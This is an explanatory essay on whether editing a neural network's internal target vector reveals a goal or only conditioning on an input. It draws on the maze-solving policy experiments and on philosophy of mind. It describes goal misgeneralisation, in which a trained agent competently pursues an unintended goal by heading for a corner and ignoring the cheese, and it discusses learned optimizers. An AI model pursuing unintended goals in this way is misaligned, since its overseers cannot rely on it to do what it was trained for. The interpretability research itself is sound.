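# Whether an Editable Goal Vector Shows Motivation or Only Input Conditioning

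## Goal vectors and the two ways of reading them

A goal vector is an editable pattern of activity inside a trained neural network that appears to specify what the network is heading for. When researchers overwrite this pattern, the network may head for a different place or work towards a different result. On one reading, they have found part of the network's goal, perhaps even its motivation. On the other, the network is simply a function, and its output changes when a quantity it depends on changes. Supporters of both readings agree that the edit has this effect but disagree about what follows from it. That question belongs partly to interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and partly to the philosophy of mind.

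### Activations, policies and steering

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and combines them according to its weights, which are numbers set by training, to produce a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and every later layer as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), so the output is the last list. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

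In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. This produces a policy, a function from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that act on several timescales, uses the standard notation π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s.

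Researchers look for variables inside a network by training probes, which are small classifiers that read a variable, such as an object's position, from the activations at one layer. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out a further difficulty with goals. Training a probe requires examples whose correct answers are already known, and although researchers can check an object's position, they have no independent record of a system's goals.

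Steering changes a network's activations while it runs, without retraining. The basic operation in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) is to replace the activation at a chosen layer and let the forward pass continue from there. A milder form adds a scaled vector αv to the existing activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Either way, behaviour changes only if the activation mediates the input's effect on the output, meaning that some of that effect passes through it. Retargeting is steering that makes a system head for a different target.

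### Why a target that matters can be edited

Many policies take a target as an extra input by design. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the practice to work by Schmidhuber and Huber in 1990 and 1991, in which extra input patterns specified which task a learning system should do next. The modern notation is π(a | s, g), where a is the action, s the observed situation and g the target.

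*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives a simple example. The network takes four numbers, two for the agent's position on a grid and two for the target's. It passes them through two hidden layers of 128 units each and outputs one number, an estimate of how good it is to be at that position given that target. To move, the agent scores the position that each available action would lead to and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the best score. Changing the target coordinates changes the scores and so, in many positions, the move.

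The general argument takes two lines. To say that a policy depends on g is to say that for some situation s, some action a and some pair of targets g₁ and g₂,

π(a | s, g₁) ≠ π(a | s, g₂).

If an agent is in situation s with target g₁ and we overwrite g₁ with g₂, the probabilities of its actions change. The same happens whether g is an input or the network computes it partway through a forward pass, as long as the later layers depend on it. A successful edit therefore proves only that the agent's actions depend causally on g.

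If editing the vector changes behaviour, the pattern is not just a by-product that correlates with the behaviour. A probe cannot rule that out. But Joshi and colleagues point out that an edit shows only that the variable is sufficient to change behaviour on average, in the conditions tested. It does not show that the variable is necessary, because other pathways might produce the same change. The added vector may also mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the network never uses on its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the range of prompts. Joshi and colleagues say that steering identifies a "control handle". They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method supported.

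Retargeting does more than change behaviour, as a defender of goals will point out, because the agent goes to the place the edit specifies. In the four-number network, giving the agent false coordinates for its own position would also change its moves, but would not reliably send it to that position. Still, the match between edit and destination is a property of the function π(a | s, g), and very simple functions have it. For example, a table for a grid of 25 squares could list the first step of the shortest route for every pair of current and target squares. An agent that only looks up its next step in this 625-entry table would reliably reach any square set as its target.

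### The case for each reading

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give the best-known statement of the goal reading in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, where they edited activations that track a piece of cheese in a maze. They describe "retargetable goal representations" and liken the editable activations to an "internal motivational API" (an API is the interface through which one program issues commands to another). A serious argument for this reading is that if motivation exists in any physical system, it consists of parts that are not themselves motivated, such as neurons or multiplications. Showing that a goal vector is "only" a number feeding into later layers is therefore no objection, since every goal would look like that when examined closely enough. The number should be judged by its role, and a variable that organises many different actions in many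 situations around one destination has much of the role that people give to goals.

The lookup table is also a less damaging example than it seems, because tables do not scale. If each of the 25 squares can be either wall or floor, there are about 33.5 million possible layouts, and the shortest routes differ between them. A network of limited size would need a general method of finding routes to reach its edited target in layouts absent from its training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) builds on the hope that advanced systems will contain an internal search process that takes a target and returns a plan, so that changing the target would redirect the whole search. If a goal vector turned out to be the input to such a process, it would be hard to object to calling it a "goal".

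Commenters on Wentworth's proposal doubt that training produces such a process. One argues that search takes a lot of computation and that training favours shortcuts tuned to the task. A chess engine's shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would be useless if the goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. But shortcuts can be retargetable too. "Take whichever step brings the target closer" is a compact rule that works in new layouts without any planning, at least when no wall is in the way. *Searching for Goals* calls this kind of behaviour "goal-conditioned reflexes".

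The conditioning reading starts from the notation, which leaves open what g stands for. Klissarov and colleagues note that designers have used g for an index that picks one behaviour from a set, a learned code with no obvious meaning, a piece of a program, an English sentence, and a place to reach. Treating the entry as a goal, they write, "imposes a semantic interpretation" on it. Their formal definition of a goal also includes a reward function that scores states by that goal and a continuation function that sets the timescale for reaching it, but the policy π(a | s, g) receives only the vector g.

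Redirecting behaviour also does not show that the edited state is a goal, because other states steer behaviour too. A person walks to the kitchen because she wants food and believes that the food is there, and changing either state would send her somewhere else. Chalmers says that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Since action depends on both states, one redirected action cannot show which of them the experimenter changed. An activation that stands for "cheese, top left" could be a belief about where the cheese is or a goal of getting to the top left. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar worry about a proposal to identify agents by whether they can be redirected, since intervening on almost any variable in a causal model changes the distribution of outcomes.

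Under the conditioning reading, networks may have goals, but the edit alone is not enough to show one. The argument from dependence seems decisive on that point. Supporting the goal reading requires further evidence about what the rest of the network does with the variable.

### Three claims about an edited variable

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims of increasing strength:

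- The causal claim: the variable causes behaviour.
- The selection claim: the system uses the variable to select actions that reach the target.
- The wanting claim: the system wants the target.

A successful edit supports the causal claim, within the limits already described. The selection claim is stronger, because it concerns why the system takes one action rather than another. Every action in the 625-entry table leads to the target, but only because whoever compiled the table worked out the routes beforehand. If a door closed, the table would still contain the old routes.

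Evidence for the selection claim has to come from how a system behaves when circumstances change, and it can take three forms. Persistence means continuing to pursue the same target over time, across contexts and after disturbances. Pursuit despite obstacles means finding another route to the target when the usual one is blocked. Counterfactual flexibility means choosing different actions for the same target when the effects of actions change. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this flexibility.

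That definition is demanding enough to exclude a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They also exclude most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because a policy with frozen weights will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. The adaptation happened during training, and on their account the agent is the training process. Chalmers, by contrast, says that a thermostat has the goal of a room at 70 degrees, in a broad sense of "goal" that requires no mind. The two accounts need not disagree about anything the thermostat does. They set different standards for using the word, and Chalmers expects disputes about which states are really beliefs to be at least partly verbal.

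The wanting claim is the least settled. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse would count as wanting cheese if it wanted it only tomorrow, or only together with olives. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any such measure records how well a formal model fits a system. This conclusion is most serious for the wanting claim. Once an experimenter has fixed a description of the target, they can test whether the system changes its actions when the effects of those actions change. Choosing the description remains a problem, because "reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow thing" may fit every observation equally well.

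### Where the target comes from

How the target got into the system also affects what an edit can reveal. In the simplest case, the target comes from outside, like the coordinates in the four-number network or an instruction in English. Another part of the same machine can also count as outside. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, describe hierarchical agents in which a "manager" sets subgoals for a "worker". Changing a target of this kind is like giving a new instruction, and we would expect a system trained to follow instructions to follow it.

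A network may instead compute the target from its observations. A maze-solving network, for example, receives an image of the maze, and its layers extract the cheese's location for later layers to use. An experimenter has to find this variable before editing it. A successful edit is therefore more informative about the network's internal organisation, though no more informative about whether the network wants anything.

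The target may also be fixed in the weights. A policy that always heads for the top-right corner may have no activation that represents the corner, and then there is no g to overwrite. Chalmers draws a parallel distinction in minds between active states, such as a judgement someone is making now, and standing states, such as a belief a person keeps while asleep. Active states would correspond to activations and standing states to weights. So a failed search for an editable goal vector is weak evidence that a system has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that a goal may lie partly in the environment. Their example is a mouse that learns to search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow.

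These arrangements can be combined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which concerns trained systems that themselves search for ways to meet an objective, distinguishes an objective built in by training from information about an objective supplied by the input. It also describes a mixed case, in which training gives the system an objective that refers to whatever the input specifies. A cheese-seeking network could work in much the same way, with the image supplying the cheese's location and the weights supplying the tendency to go wherever the cheese appears to be. Editing the location could then redirect the network completely without changing its tendency to seek cheese.

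## The maze-solving network whose target could be edited

Mini and colleagues edited their maze-solving network's internal representation of the cheese's location. This may have changed only where the network went, or it may have changed something closer to a goal. Their study contains evidence on both possibilities, which they debated with readers in the comments under their first write-up.

### A network trained with cheese in one corner

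Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new circumstances. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so its output keeps the image's layout. The network has no memory. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and computes the probabilities of five actions: moving in one of four directions, or staying put.

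The mazes fit on a 25×25 grid and contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. After 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, the agent found the cheese almost every time.

Mini and colleagues then tested the agent with cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In one maze described in the first write-up, it set off for the corner when it was only three squares from the cheese.

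To find a pattern in the agent's choices, the researchers looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits off from the route to the top-right corner. They left out mazes with cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it lay near the top-right corner and when the walk to it from the decision square was short. The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter.

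Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. A commenter who defends this view points out that the network must have learned more than "go to the top-right region", because an agent that stopped on reaching that region would usually have missed the cheese. "Go to the cheese" does not fit either, since the agent often ignores the cheese.

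The regression supports the part about context, but it is less clear that it supports the part about goals, because it shows only that certain distances predict where the agent ends up. Two attractions whose strength varies with distance would produce the same figures, and a moth near two lamps might fit a similar regression. The two proposed goals also don't explain every case. In one maze the agent settled far below the top-right region without going to the cheese, and the researchers admit that they had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. The important point for the editing experiments is that the cheese competes with a pull towards the top right that persists when there is no cheese.

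### Editing one activation out of 32,768

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values moved when the cheese moved. For example, the values in channel 55 are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When they set all of channel 55 to zero, the agent became slightly less drawn to the cheese and otherwise behaved as before.

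The researchers then tried moving the positive values themselves. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching cell in the 16×16 grid, set that one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the forward pass continue. The picture of the maze stayed the same, as did the other 32,767 activations at that layer. Because the network has no memory, they had to repeat the edit at every step. The agent often walked to the chosen part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

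The researchers tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on a single maze, and it is higher than the values the channel normally takes, so the edit exaggerates the network's own signal. The edit also leaves the positive values for the real cheese in place, so the channel marks two locations at once. When the researchers replaced the whole channel with a uniform negative value and one positive peak, they could retarget the agent about as well, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less.

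To measure success, they removed the cheese and took every open square in turn as the target. For a direct route of t steps, they multiplied the probabilities that the policy gave to the correct action at each step, then took the t-th root:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

P is a kind of average probability of taking the right step, which makes long and short routes comparable. An agent that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2. In 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 over all open squares with the edit to channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when the researchers edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

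These scores are per-step probabilities, not arrival rates. If the agent takes the right step with probability 0.647 each time, its chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move or a pause is only about 1.3%, rising to about 2.6% at 0.695. The agent will arrive more often than this because it can recover from a wrong move. Still, the edit evidently attracts the agent to a place without completely controlling it.

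The averages also hide large differences between regions. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and by default follows the route to the top right. Editing the seven most effective channels gave a score of about 0.9 for targets on that route, but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. The edit still raised the score at every distance. A commenter asked how often the team could send the agent to particular corners of the largest mazes. One of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would work 50% of the time for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, but had not calculated the rates.

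### Why some places were harder to reach

Part of the explanation is that the edits were incomplete. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that does not pass through the eleven channels. But this does not explain why the edits worked better in some regions than in others.

Real cheese shows a similar pattern. Its distance from the top-right corner was the most useful of the regression's three predictors. Removing it lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In one maze the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the top right, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese further from that corner.

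A simple explanation is that the network was rewarded only for approaching cheese in the top-right region, so nothing in training required it to respond as strongly to cheese elsewhere. Heading for the top right was also nearly always a good start. Networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese only in the top-right 1×1 or 2×2 region did not pursue it outside the top-right 5×5 region at all. If the edit makes the network respond as though cheese were at the chosen square, it should have less effect where real cheese has less effect.

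That pattern would be surprising if channel 55 were the target input of a general route-finder, like the internal search process that Wentworth hoped to retarget. A route-finder that could accept any square as its destination should work about as well whether or not cheese had appeared there in training. The maze network is therefore good evidence for a retargetable response to cheese, but poor evidence for a retargetable search.

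Mini and colleagues also found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice, even after they accounted for walking distance. The two can differ widely, since cheese on the other side of a wall may be two squares away in a straight line and twenty on foot. Because training discounts later rewards, the choices of an agent that took the best route would depend only on walking distance. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese.

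The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is rather thin. Straight-line distance and walking distance are correlated at 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and removing straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Its published coefficient is +0.523 in a regression with six predictors and −0.516 in one with three, although the paper reports that the sign never flipped. Among 13 related networks, the coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The researchers say they are strongly confident in the effect of walking distance and more cautious about straight-line distance.

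Even if the effect is real, it concerns the decision to go for the cheese, and the agent may still be good at finding its way there. This agent solved nearly all of its training mazes, whereas a rule such as "move towards the cheese" would get stuck behind walls. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) suggests how a network might do this. In the last convolutional layer of a maze-solving policy, the activations of one channel summed to more than 35 in two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in six others. By that layer, the network seems to have combined the location of the cheese with the layout of the walls to get a direction.

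It is unclear how the network turns a location into a route. It could compare possible routes, or it could apply many local rules about corridors and dead ends. The architecture makes comparing routes harder, because the network has only 15 convolutional layers and each passes information only a short distance across the grid. In either case, this step seems to happen after channel 55.

### Do the channels carry only the cheese's location?

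If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, then copying their values from a different maze should make no difference if the cheese is in the same place in both. Copying them from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the agent act as if its own cheese had moved. Mini and colleagues tested both predictions with a method they call resampling, in which they ran the network on a second maze, recorded the eleven channels, and inserted the recorded values while the network processed the first maze.

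Across 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. In individual mazes, the agent headed for the location of the other maze's cheese if that location was near the top right. When the other maze's cheese was in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

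A second test covered every open square in 30 mazes and measured the average change in the action probabilities. For comparison, the researchers resampled eleven channels chosen at random from the rest. In a smaller check, they compared channel 55 with channel 52, one of the others.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
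| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The location of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels but very little for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. However, when the cheese has not moved, the disturbance to the cheese-tracking channels is still 0.88%, about 70% of the 1.26% measured when it has. If these channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% figure should be close to zero, yet it is higher than the figure for channels about which the researchers had made no claim.

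In the first write-up, Mini and colleagues report that Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, found these results a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. One explanation they offer is that they had probably picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, so any disturbance would show up more strongly. The comparison between channels 55 and 52 fits this. Their other explanation is that the average cannot distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

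The second explanation is persuasive, because most squares in a maze are corridors where the agent has little to decide. The 40% and 11% figures come from the squares where the location of the cheese should matter most, and there the contrast is much clearer. But the first explanation accounts only for the size of the disturbance, not for why there is any when the cheese is in the same place. The channels mainly record where the cheese is, but the paper accepts that they also affect behaviour weakly in some other way.

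### Subtracting the cheese

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the researchers had found a motivation. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of activations halfway through the network:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step in that maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The agent mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so general damage to the network does not explain the effect.

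The result is guaranteed only at the starting square, where subtracting the difference leaves exactly the activations the network would have had without cheese. In a toy example from the write-up, a layer has only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the agent moves and the activations become (0, 0), subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), which a maze without cheese would not necessarily produce.

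The vector seems to transfer between mazes only when the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The vector from one maze did nothing in a second maze with the cheese in a different place, but it worked in a third with the cheese in the same place. The team had first thought that the vector might be a general "cheese motivation", which should carry over from one maze to another. Adding a vector of that kind should also make the agent pursue cheese more strongly, but adding this one had almost no effect.

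Peli Grietzer, one of the lead authors, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular location. This explains both failures. A vector that blocks detection in one location would not block it elsewhere, and strengthening the signal adds nothing when the network already detects the cheese. The researchers tested this by comparing the edited network in a maze with cheese to the unedited network in the same maze with the cheese removed. In many mazes, the two behaved identically.

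In a few mazes they did not, and the team's two accounts differ in emphasis. The first write-up says that subtracting the vector does not produce a policy that acts as if it cannot see the cheese. An appendix to the later paper says that subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese" at a location and calls this an important approximation. The later wording seems fairer. The exceptions show that the vector also does something else, but Grietzer's suggestion, unlike the "cheese motivation" hypothesis, correctly predicted where the vector would transfer.

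A commenter who was also fairly sure that the agent had stopped seeing the cheese proposed testing this further by subtracting the cheese at successively later layers. Subtracting it from the input image would erase it, and subtracting it at a later layer should have much the same effect as long as the network is still identifying what the image contains. The layer where subtraction stops having this effect would then show where the network begins to plan its moves. If the network has a boundary between perceiving and planning, this test could show which side the cheese vector is on.

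The researchers also made a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that the agent could get further into the top-right corner, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the agent more strongly towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes too. The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority.

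This looks more like a change of motivation than the cheese vector does, because there is no object in the corner for the network to detect. But the two mazes have different walls, so the vector might instead make the network respond as if a path to the corner were open. The researchers did not run a check like the one they ran for the cheese vector, such as comparing the edited network with an unedited one in a maze that has such a path, so the result does not rule out either explanation.

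### Belief or motivation?

The first write-up presents channel 55 as a possible part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why it was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's model of the cheese's location, and channel 55 changes when the cheese is moved. Philosophers would call such a state descriptive (representing how things are) rather than directive (representing what to bring about).

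Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's location, but that each seems to act as a "perceptual gate", starting its own computation that encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

Turner defined "cheese-seeking motivation" more broadly, as roughly whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a place in the maze that tracks the cheese's location when there is cheese. Changing the network's representation of that location would then be one way of changing the agent's motivation. He also argued that motivation must reduce to parts that are not themselves motivated, and he expected this idea to feel strange at first.

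The commenter agreed that changing a belief about the cheese could redirect the agent, but did not expect edits to beliefs to give reliable control over a smarter agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, the same change of belief could lead to very different actions depending on the plan. To get it to "put the red balls in the blue basket", one would have to edit something else, perhaps its values. Turner accepted this, and said he mainly wanted to understand how training builds motivation, rather than to control advanced systems in this way.

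By the end, Turner and the commenter agreed about what the edit could do but still disagreed about what to call the thing edited. Turner's point about reduction does not settle this disagreement, because beliefs must also reduce to simple operations. It answers the claim that no number in a network could be part of a motivation, but the commenter had not claimed that.

Turner's definition includes channel 55, but it is hard to see what it excludes. The pixels that show the cheese also attract the agent to the cheese's location, and moving them redirects the agent better than any of the edits, yet few people would call those pixels part of its motivation. Turner could reply that he means only computations inside the network, but the definition would still include the early layers that distinguish the cheese from the background. If everything from detecting cheese to choosing a step counts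 as motivation, the word no longer makes the distinction the commenter was asking about.

Grietzer's answer is more specific, and the study partly supports it. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze. A separate analysis suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. This counts against the idea that all eleven channels are copies of one record that the network always uses in the same way. Even so, a perceptual gate is part of perception, and if seeing cheese in a certain place starts a computation that pursues it, that computation is a better candidate for the motivation than the gate is. The researchers write that they do not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

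The arrangement may also be limited to agents with one kind of target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026) did not find a dedicated channel for each target in an agent that had to collect several keys and a gem.

The experiments settle some of this by showing that the eleven channels affect where the agent goes, mostly by carrying the location of the cheese. The cheese vector's effects depended on where the cheese was, which also favours perception over motivation. The commenter's description of channel 55 as something like a belief therefore fits the data better than calling it a motivation, at least if "belief" means only an internal record that the network relies on.

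Whether the network also has a goal is a separate question. This agent uses the cheese's location only to go there, so changing its record of that location would send it to the same place as changing its destination. An agent that sometimes had to fetch cheese and sometimes had to avoid it would be more revealing, because a false location would change what it avoided as well as what it approached.

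The network's lack of memory also limits what anyone can conclude from the agent's steady progress towards an edited target. The network cannot carry a destination over from one step to the next. In ordinary mazes the picture shows the cheese at every step, and in the retargeting experiments the researchers supplied the target location at every step. If they had stopped halfway, the agent would have chosen its next step from the picture alone.

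## What would make a represented target a goal

Whether channel 55 holds a belief or part of a motivation depends partly on what a goal is. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several conditions that a represented target must meet to count as a goal. Some concern the variable itself, while others concern the system that uses it or the training that produced that system. The same edit can therefore count as changing a goal under one condition but not under another.

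### Belief, desire or both

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires by direction of fit. In the terms of PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a belief has a "mind-to-world" direction because its function is to represent the world accurately, while a desire has a "world-to-mind" direction because its function is to make the world fit it. A mismatch should be resolved by changing the belief in the first case and the world in the second.

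*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) illustrates the difference with a shopping list. A shopper uses the list to decide what to put in the bag, so the bag should come to match the list. If someone uses the same list as an inventory, it should match what is already in the bag, and any mismatch is an error in the list. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. The writing is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell which use a list has by examining it alone, and the same is true of a number in a network.

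The response to a mismatch is more revealing. Suppose a variable in a maze-solving network marks square X. The variable could be read as a description that places the cheese at X. If someone moves the cheese, the network recomputes the variable from the new picture and the mark moves too, as it should for a description. The variable could also be read as a directive for the agent to be at X. The agent starts the run on a different square and walks to the mark, which stays where it is, as it should for a directive. The variable therefore responds to mismatches both as a description of the cheese's location and as a directive for the agent's.

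Millikan argues that some representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, both describe the world and direct action. A honeybee's dance, for example, represents where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. The bees do not need to combine a belief about nectar with a separate desire for it. Millikan points out that purely descriptive representations of facts and purely directive representations of goals are useless until they are combined. A creature therefore needs some capacity for practical inference before it can keep descriptive and directive representations separate.

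If a network uses the cheese's location only to approach the cheese, we don't have to choose between calling its representation of that location a belief and calling it a motivation. The distinction matters once the system can use the location for more than one purpose, as an agent that sometimes had to avoid cheese would. One state would then represent the location and another would determine whether to approach or avoid it, and an experimenter could edit either one alone.

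The pushmi-pullyu label may be too broad, though. Teleosemantic theories derive what a representation means from its function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if such a theory treats simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, it must treat all representations that way. If he is right, the label does not distinguish an edited target from any other representation.

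Some philosophers reject the forced choice even for people. The Humean theory of motivation holds that motivation always requires a desire, but "besire" theorists think that belief-like states can sometimes motivate without one. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* argues that desires are themselves beliefs, and that this is compatible with the difference in direction of fit. In *Directive Content*, Patrick Butlin raises a related puzzle. He writes that we do not know what makes a representation an instruction to act rather than a description of the act as valuable. The four-number network described earlier, for example, scores each position by how good it is to be there, which looks like a description of value, but the agent uses the scores only to choose its moves.

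### Goals as reference signals

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, a goal is one kind of input, whereas on the conditioning reading "input" and "goal" are rival descriptions. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took the first step toward the cybernetic view in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), where they reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A system controlled this way measures how far it is from its goal and uses that difference to correct its next movement, as a target-seeking torpedo does.

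Powers developed the idea in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In his account, the goal is a reference signal inside the system. A comparator subtracts the current perception from this signal, and the difference, or error, drives action that reduces it.

A heated room is a simple case. Let r be the temperature set on the dial, p the temperature of the room, and d the temperature the room would have without heating. If the heater adds k degrees for every degree of error, then

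p = d + k(r − p), so p = (kr + d) / (k + 1).

With k = 9, a dial set to 20 °C and an unheated temperature of 5 °C, the room settles at 18.5 °C. If the weather lowers the unheated temperature by ten degrees, the room cools by only one degree. If someone turns the dial down by ten degrees instead, the room cools by nine.

A thermostat's dial setting and the weather are both inputs that affect the room's temperature. The dial setting counts as a goal because the control loop counteracts the effects of changes in the weather and makes the temperature follow changes in the setting. A critic of the goal reading would therefore have to show that a goal vector is a different kind of input from the dial setting.

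The equation also exposes a limit on what a successful edit can reveal. Suppose an experimenter leaves the dial alone but makes the thermometer read b degrees too high. The error becomes r − (p + b), and the room settles at

p = [k(r − b) + d] / (k + 1),

exactly as if someone had turned the dial down by b degrees. The heater responds only to the difference between the two signals, so nobody could tell from the room's temperature whether the experimenter had changed the goal or the perception. They would need to find something that uses one signal without the other, such as a display connected to the thermometer. An edited target variable is ambiguous in the same way until researchers know what else in the network uses it.

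The maze-solving network forms a feedback loop through its environment, because each new picture shows where the agent is after its last step. In the 1943 version of the theory, the guiding signals come from the goal itself, but an empty square that an experimenter has marked sends no signal. Powers's version suits the editing experiments better, because an internal reference signal can specify a state of affairs that does not exist.

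The 625-entry lookup table is also part of such a loop. If someone pushes the agent onto another square, it will look up the right step from there. Like a thermostat, the table corrects for being in the wrong state. Neither corrects for a change in what its actions do, such as a closed door for the agent or a rewired heater for the thermostat.

### The thermostat objection

Critics of the cybernetic view object that it counts too many things as having goals, including every thermostat. Some philosophers accept that thermostats have goals and distinguish degrees of goal-directedness. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. He uses "aims" to mean only that attributing the goal to the system helps people predict, understand or control it. Bacteria qualify,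 but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. Dung reserves a higher degree of goal-directedness for systems that represent the value of outcomes separately from the effects of actions and combine the two when they choose.

*Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses "wants" in a behavioural sense. It says a system wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human desires. A thermostat would not qualify, because it doesn't anticipate obstacles. But if "want" has this meaning, saying that a network wants its target adds little to the selection claim, and people who deny that the network "really" wants its target are using the word in a different sense.

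Another response is to set a stricter requirement for the representation. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome as conditions vary. A state counts as one only if we can separate its contribution to the outcome from any particular behaviour of the system. A thermostat's dial setting seems to fail this requirement because its only effect is to switch one heater on or off.

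An edited target in a maze is a better candidate for a goal, because the same mark leads the agent up from one square and left from another. How much better depends on whether we count "approaching the mark" as a single behaviour. If we do, the network may have no other use for the variable. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive representations much more sparingly, and it is reasonable to begin by withholding the label from variables with only one use.

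### Goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske's theory of action excludes the thermostat for a different reason: engineers built in its response to cold. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and that state comes to cause pecking because eating the pellets is rewarding. A trained network's record of where the cheese is would probably qualify too.

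Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak, because AlexNet also meets them. AlexNet is an image classifier trained by supervised learning, using labelled examples, to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activations in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal, although it has a function, as a heart does.

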